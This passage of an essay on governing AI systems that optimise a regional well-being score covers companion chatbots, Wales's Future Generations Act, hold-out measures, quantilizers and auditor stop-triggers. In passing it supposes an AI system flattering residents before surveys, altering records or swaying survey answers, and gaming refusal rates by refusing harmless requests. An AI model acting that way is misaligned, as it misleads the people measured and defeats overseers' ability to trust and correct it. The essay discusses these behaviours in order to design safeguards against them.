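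The harm can also reach people who never use a chatbot. Suppose ten villagers still meet every Thursday after the clinic closes. The council offers companion chatbots, and five of the ten stop coming. Their loneliness falls by 2 points each. The other five now have four people to talk to instead of nine, and their loneliness rises by 1 point each. Average loneliness falls by half a point, so the council reports a success, but the number of pairs who can meet on a Thursday drops from 45 to 10.

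There is some evidence that chatbots take the place of human company. In the one-year follow-up survey in *Living with AI Companions*, Character.AI users who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with people in person. Those who spent less time with people reported lower well-being. The links were weak, and the survey measured chatbot use and social contact at the same time, so people with few friends may have turned to chatbots.

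The case for AI companions begins with the point that loneliness is itself a serious harm. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) notes that the remedies with the best record involve good one-to-one contact with another person, who may not be available. A widow who can't leave her house and lies awake at three in the morning has no weekly group to give up, so a chatbot gives her conversation when she would otherwise have none.

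Research gives this case mixed support. *Living with AI Companions* cites some studies in which companions reduced loneliness or helped users feel heard, and others that link their use to greater loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent three weeks either chatting with the companion Replika or playing word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, among the study's 183 participants, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people, and the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot.

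That trial doesn't support the fear of rapid harm, but VanderWeele and Teubner's prediction is about effects over years, and they ask for longer trials that measure loneliness and new relationships. They concede that effects on non-users will be harder to measure. A trial that gave chatbots to scattered individuals would miss the effects on people like the five villagers left behind on Thursdays.

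The evidence is still too weak to justify taking an AI companion away from an adult who has nobody else. Nor can the council yet count a fall in reported loneliness as a success without checking whether people still see one another. The uncertainty is greatest for children, who may have no friendships to compare with a chatbot, whereas the retired man remembers his neighbours. A six-year-old who grows up confiding in a chatbot may truthfully say at thirty-six that she isn't lonely, even if she has never had a close friend.

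## Safeguards and alternatives to a single outcome measure

Officials can make a flourishing measure harder to corrupt and limit the damage when it fails, but they can't fully protect it from these problems. Wales has tried several safeguards. In 2015 it became the first country to give its public bodies a legal duty towards the well-being of future generations.

### Wales's duty to future generations

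The Well-being of Future Generations Act sets seven goals: a Wales that is prosperous, resilient, healthier, more equal and globally responsible, with cohesive communities and a vibrant culture in which the Welsh language thrives. The duty to pursue these goals covers 56 public bodies, including councils and health boards, according to *Fit for the Future?* (2026), a review by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. Each body sets its own objectives and must follow five ways of working, such as preventing problems and involving the people affected. A commissioner advises and reviews these bodies, and the Auditor General examines how they apply the Act. The Welsh Government reports each year on 50 national indicators and 17 milestones, as its *Wellbeing of Wales Report 2025* (2025) describes.

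Audit Wales' *No time to lose* (2025) found that, ten years on, the Act had influenced long-term plans and some daily decisions but was not driving the system-wide change its makers intended. Some bodies gave the Act little or no explicit thought, and some health bodies set objectives that seemed unconnected to their daily work. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026) reports a clearer gain, with all 13 local boards of public bodies now working on climate risk assessments, compared with half before the commissioner's 2025 report.

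The Act calls for prevention, but much of the extra money went to hospitals. Spending on hospital services rose by 39 percent after inflation between 2014–15 and 2022–23, while government funding for culture and sport fell by 17 percent in the decade to 2024–25. An ageing population explains part of this.

Half of the 20 assessments made against the milestones show improvement since 2015. Volunteering has passed its milestone, but people's own ratings of their mental well-being have fallen since 2016–17, according to the Welsh Government's *Wellbeing of Wales 2025* (2025). These figures do not show what the Act achieved, because it applies to the whole country, which leaves no part of Wales without it for comparison, and because the period included Brexit and a pandemic.

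Public bodies don't have to use the 50 indicators when they judge their own progress, so the indicators have remained monitoring measures. Managers have no reason to manipulate them, but also little reason to look at them. Both reviews criticise public bodies for ignoring the indicators, not for manipulating them. Narrower targets kept their influence. Audit Wales found that the health service's performance framework concentrated on a 62-day target for cancer care and included no measures of how many people got cancer, survived it or died of it. A five-year target of 20,000 affordable homes risked encouraging a slow start and a rush at the end.

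### A second measure that nobody is rewarded for

A hold-out measure, like the federal test in Kentucky, lets an institution attach consequences to a score and still find out when the score has stopped working. The region's council could pay managers based on the relationships score and have a university ask other residents different questions about the same subject. If the score rose by 0.5 points and the university's measure by 0.1, the council would have good reason to doubt most of the gain.

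Comparing the main score with a second measure works against tricks that affect only one of them. It fails if people's standards change, or if a chatbot leaves them wanting less company, because both measures then move together. It also fails if the council punishes managers for a gap between the two, because managers then have a reason to raise both. The council would do better to treat the gap as a reason to inspect the main score.

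Carnegie UK, an independent foundation, publishes an index in *Life in the UK Wales 2025* (2025) that could serve as a hold-out for Wales as long as no money depends on it. But a hold-out needs enough respondents, and the Welsh Government's own national survey reached only about 6,000 people in 2024–25, after problems with fieldwork. Spread evenly over 22 council areas, that is about 270 people each. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, each area's average has a margin of error of about 0.24 points, which is too imprecise to detect a small manipulation.

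The council could also rotate the indicators that count, or keep them secret until the year is over. Suppose it asks residents 50 questions and then draws five by lot to decide managers' rewards. A trick that raises one answer costs a manager £300 in effort and earns £1,000 if that question is drawn. The chance of that is one in ten, so the expected reward is £100, which is less than the trick costs. Improving bus services is still worthwhile for the manager because it raises many answers at once. The council keeps its long-run record because residents answer all 50 questions every year.

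Rotating the questions doesn't prevent tricks that raise every answer, such as holding the survey after the summer fair, or an AI system learning to flatter residents before an interview. Keeping the questions secret also prevents residents from objecting to them. Publishing the full list before the survey and the selection afterwards avoids most of this problem. There is little direct evidence for rotation in government, though the federal test that exposed Kentucky's inflated scores kept many of its questions secret, which made it hard for teachers to drill pupils on them.

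### Who measures and who chooses the weights

Independent measurement stops managers from timing a survey to get better results, such as by holding it the week after a fair, and removes pressure to bury bad results. Britain publishes its 60 national well-being measures as official statistics, produced "impartially and free from political influence", according to *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026). However, an independent office can still measure the wrong thing, and its independence depends on who pays for it.

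Funding arrangements can weaken a watchdog, as in Wales. The government there funds the commissioner who assesses its record, and an accounting problem prevents the commissioner from carrying over reserves to pay for formal reviews. The Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee called this unacceptable and suggested that the Senedd appoint and fund the commissioner directly.

Independent statisticians have no special authority to decide how much friendship matters compared with health. Ruan and colleagues say that the organisation deploying an AI system should not set the weights and minimum levels alone. A citizens' assembly, whose members are ordinary residents selected by lot, has a better claim to set them. In a similar exercise, Wales's environment agency held a conversation with more than 3,000 people about nature, then asked a citizens' assembly to turn the results into a vision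 for 2050.

Assemblies make the weights more legitimate, but they don't stop people from gaming the total or make the weights precise. In the earlier choice between two plans, Plan B wins on the weighted average once relationships get more than 25 percent of the weight. Suppose residents' preferred weights vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average of a 100-member assembly then has a standard error of 1 point, so one assembly could easily settle on 24 percent and another on 26, and they would choose opposite plans. It would be more honest to ask the assembly for a range and treat the plans as tied if the winner changes within it. This fits the view of Laukkonen and colleagues that assemblies should help map disagreements instead of forcing a consensus.

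Laukkonen and colleagues would also spread oversight among many bodies. Governments would define broad outcomes and license private regulators to enforce them, auditors would test whether a system upheld the values its community had chosen, and standing teams would respond to failures as computer emergency teams do. Communities could copy a set of rules, change the copy and follow it instead of the original. This protects people against a single authority with a mistaken idea of the good life. If three auditors of a flourishing score each miss a given flaw 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three miss it less than 1 percent of the time. If they rely on the same survey, they may miss the same flaws, and the figure could be 20 percent.

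Adding overseers can create duplication. In Wales, local boards overlap with regional partnerships and joint committees in what the Senedd committee called an "alphabet soup", and members of several public bodies complained of duplicated work. The boards also can't hold money or employ staff. With private regulators, companies may choose the most lenient one. More overseers help only if each has separate evidence and a clear power to act on it.

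### Searching less hard

Mild optimisation means pursuing a score without maximising it. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a precise version called a quantilizer. It starts with a base distribution, the range of plans people would ordinarily produce. It ranks those plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*.

Suppose the officials could plausibly have drafted any of 1,000 budgets. In most years none is disastrous, but in some years one of them is, and an error in the index gives it the highest score of all. With the same normal errors as in the earlier budget example, the results are:

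| How the system chooses | Average real gain if no budget is disastrous | Chance of choosing the disaster if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Any budget at random | 0 | 0.1% |
| Random choice from the top 10% | 0.12 points | 1% |
| Random choice from the top 1% | 0.19 points | 10% |
| The highest score | 0.23 points | 100% |

The middle rows give up some of the gain for a large reduction in danger. In general, a quantilizer is at most 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution to choose any given plan, so its expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of a plan drawn from the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the index leaves out.

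The guarantee depends on the quality of the base. If one in ten ordinary budgets neglects frail residents and scores well as a result, the whole top tenth could consist of such budgets. Risk also builds up over repeated choices. If each of 100 separate decisions has a disastrous option like the one in the table, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 percent for officials choosing at random and 63 percent for a quantilizer with *q* at 10 percent. After officials have relied on the system for years, the plans they would ordinarily produce, which form the base, may be the system's own.

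The evidence comes mainly from small simulations. In 2019 Ryan Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks and games with deliberately flawed rewards. They did better than either copying demonstrations or maximising the reward. This agrees with the theorem that an imperfect objective can be useful when it is optimised only to a limited degree.

### Revising the measure and reversing the decision

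Any definition of flourishing will need correction, and Wales has changed its own. In April 2024 the Social Partnership and Public Procurement Act replaced "decent work" with "fair work" in the goal of a prosperous Wales (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, 2025). Welsh ministers have also agreed to review the national indicators once every parliamentary term, starting after the 2026 election.

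Scheduled revision lets people add what the first list left out, but it also lets a government drop an indicator when its results are bad. The commissioner, Derek Walker, opposes continuous revision because "we'll just keep moving the goalposts", and in March 2026 the Senedd committee agreed that it was the wrong time for a review. A government can add missing indicators without hiding bad results if it fixes the review dates in advance and keeps every retired question in the survey for a few years beside its replacement. Neither rule helps with harm that takes longer to appear than the interval between reviews.

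Reversible decisions limit the harm such a mistake can do. Suppose maintaining each of the region's six closed clinics costs £200,000 a year and rebuilding one costs £5 million. Keeping all six for ten years would cost £12 million, and rebuilding them would cost £30 million. Keeping them therefore saves money on average if the chance of needing them again is above 40 percent. A lower chance is enough to justify keeping them if villagers would suffer while the clinics were being rebuilt.

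A preference for reversible choices can become a preference for doing nothing. An earlier rejection of a relief road for the M4 motorway around Newport left later governments free to build one, whereas a finished road would have been very hard to undo. In October 2026, before an announcement on the motorway, the Future Generations Commissioner urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" (Price, 2026, *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*). But drivers can't get back the hours they spent in traffic while the option stayed open, and a child can't get back ten years spent in a poor school while officials waited for evidence.

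### Judging the process

Some would judge an institution by how it makes decisions rather than by whether residents flourish. They would ask whether residents consented, whether residents can challenge a decision, and whether the institution corrects its errors. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that who rules matters less than whether people can remove bad rulers without violence. The strongest argument for this approach is that it requires neither agreement on the good life nor a thirty-year wait for results. If the council closes a clinic without consulting the villagers, they know at once that it has treated them badly.

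The main objection is that a fair process can produce a terrible result. For example, every resident of the docile region might vote for the system that made them docile.

Process criteria also need proxies. The Welsh Act mostly imposes duties about process, and public bodies largely meet its reporting requirements. Yet councils told the Senedd committee that people often ignore the reports, and one council said preparing the required assessment and plan took nearly half of each five-year cycle. Many of the nearly 350 citizens the committee consulted described official consultations as tokenistic. If the region rewarded managers for the number of consultations they held, they would probably hold more meetings without giving residents more influence. Rewarding quick answers to complaints would encourage staff to close complaints quickly.

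### Securing a minimum and preventing harm

People who can't agree on the best life often agree that hunger, violence and untreated pain are bad. An institution that focuses on preventing them has clearer aims and less excuse to interfere in private choices. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that preventing harm is easier to do, measure and defend across value systems. They report that early AI models refused almost no dangerous requests, while recent ones refuse over 97 percent.

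They object that developers end up dealing with harms one at a time, sometimes only after someone has been hurt. Slow losses may never be counted as harms. Residents of the docile region are safe, fed and healthy, so they would pass any ordinary test of minimum conditions.

Harm measures can be gamed too. A developer can raise the refusal rate by refusing harmless requests. Minimum levels can steer help away from the worst-off, because the cheapest way to reduce the number of people below a line is to help those just under it. Suppose the region has £1 million to spend and the minimum life satisfaction score is 4. Lifting someone from 3.8 to 4 costs £1,000, and lifting someone from 1 to 4 costs £10,000. Officials who count the people below the line will help 1,000 of the first group and none of the second. Officials who add up how far people fall below the line will help 100 of the second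 group, because that removes 300 points of shortfall instead of 200.

### Keeping the future open

William MacAskill uses the word viatopia for a society well placed to reach a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would be. Such a society would have a low risk of catastrophe, no small group with overwhelming power, and many moral views in open competition. Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* describes a related proposal, the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and permanent collapse, then take as long as it needed, perhaps centuries, to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible.

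The case for keeping the definition of flourishing open to revision is strongest if *No Easy Eutopia* is right that one unnoticed moral mistake could lose most of the future's value. Settling the definition now would probably lock in some errors that a society still able to change its mind might correct.

The economist Robin Hanson has objected that the long reflection would require something close to a world government to stop everyone from taking irreversible steps, and that this government might never give up its power. It could then close most of the options the reflection was meant to keep open. The region faces a smaller version of this problem. Each child has only one childhood, so the council has to choose some kind of school, and that choice will influence what the children later want.

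It is also hard to measure how open the future remains. Officials might track the share of decisions they could reverse within five years, or the number of parties on the council. Both numbers can rise without giving anyone a real choice. Closing six clinics counts as reversible if the buildings remain, even if every doctor has moved away, and five parties offer little choice if they all rely on the same AI system for their policies.

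### A design for the region

The officials could combine these ideas. The numbers here are illustrations, and residents would have to settle the real ones.

As in the earlier trial design, 20 of the 40 districts get the AI system by lottery while the rest wait ten years, and officials draft their own budget before they see the system's advice. The system considers budgets similar to the ones officials draft, discards any that breach a minimum level or a legal right, and picks at random from the highest-scoring tenth. Officials can reject its choice. Three of the six village clinics, also chosen by lottery, close first, and the council keeps the buildings for ten years.

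Every year a statistics office interviews 1,000 residents in each district, visiting frail people at home. It measures VanderWeele's six domains and autonomy, asks people to rate their past, and records facts such as how many friends they saw last week. A university asks 4,000 other residents different questions as a hold-out. The AI system takes no part in either survey, and its developers never use the answers as a training reward. The council sees only group results.

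Managers earn a fixed salary and a small bonus for things they can most easily improve by doing the job well, such as treating patients within a week. An auditor telephones some of the patients to check. No bonus, promotion or district budget depends on a survey score.

The regional parliament appoints the auditor and sets the funding for ten years at a time. Unlike the Welsh commissioner, the auditor can stop the system without the council's agreement. Every four years a new assembly of 100 residents reviews the definition of flourishing, the minimum levels and the range of weights, and only the assembly can approve a restart after a halt.

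| What the auditor finds | What stops |
|---|---|
| Villages without a clinic fall 0.5 points further behind the others on relationships | Further closures, while the council reopens the three clinics |
| A group falls below a minimum level, or a decision violates a right | The plan responsible |
| The main score rises 0.15 points more than the hold-out over two years | Use of the score to choose budgets |
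| The system alters a record or tries to influence survey answers | The whole system |
| Officials in a guided district can't produce a workable budget without the system in a yearly test | Expansion to new districts |
| Too few residents answer the survey | All new plans from the system |

The first trigger shows how hard it is to choose these numbers. With 300 interviews in each of the six villages and ordinary local changes of about 0.2 points, the difference between the two groups has a standard error of about 0.21. A trigger at 0.5 would go off by chance about once in a hundred surveys. It would catch a true loss of 0.8 points more than nine times in ten, but a true loss of 0.5 only half the time. A lower trigger would catch more real losses, but it would also reopen more clinics when no real loss had occurred.

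Together, the surveys need about 46,000 interviews a year. At £100 each, that is £4.6 million, or £4.60 per resident.

The triggers give people new reasons to distort the results. Villagers who want their clinic back gain by giving low answers, and managers may relax while a loss stays at 0.4, below the trigger. The auditor can compare answers with the number of friends people report seeing, and should publish every loss, however small. But if the system changes what residents want, the results of both surveys may improve and no trigger will go off. To detect that change, the assembly would have to visit the waiting districts and ask what people there still do that its own members have given up.
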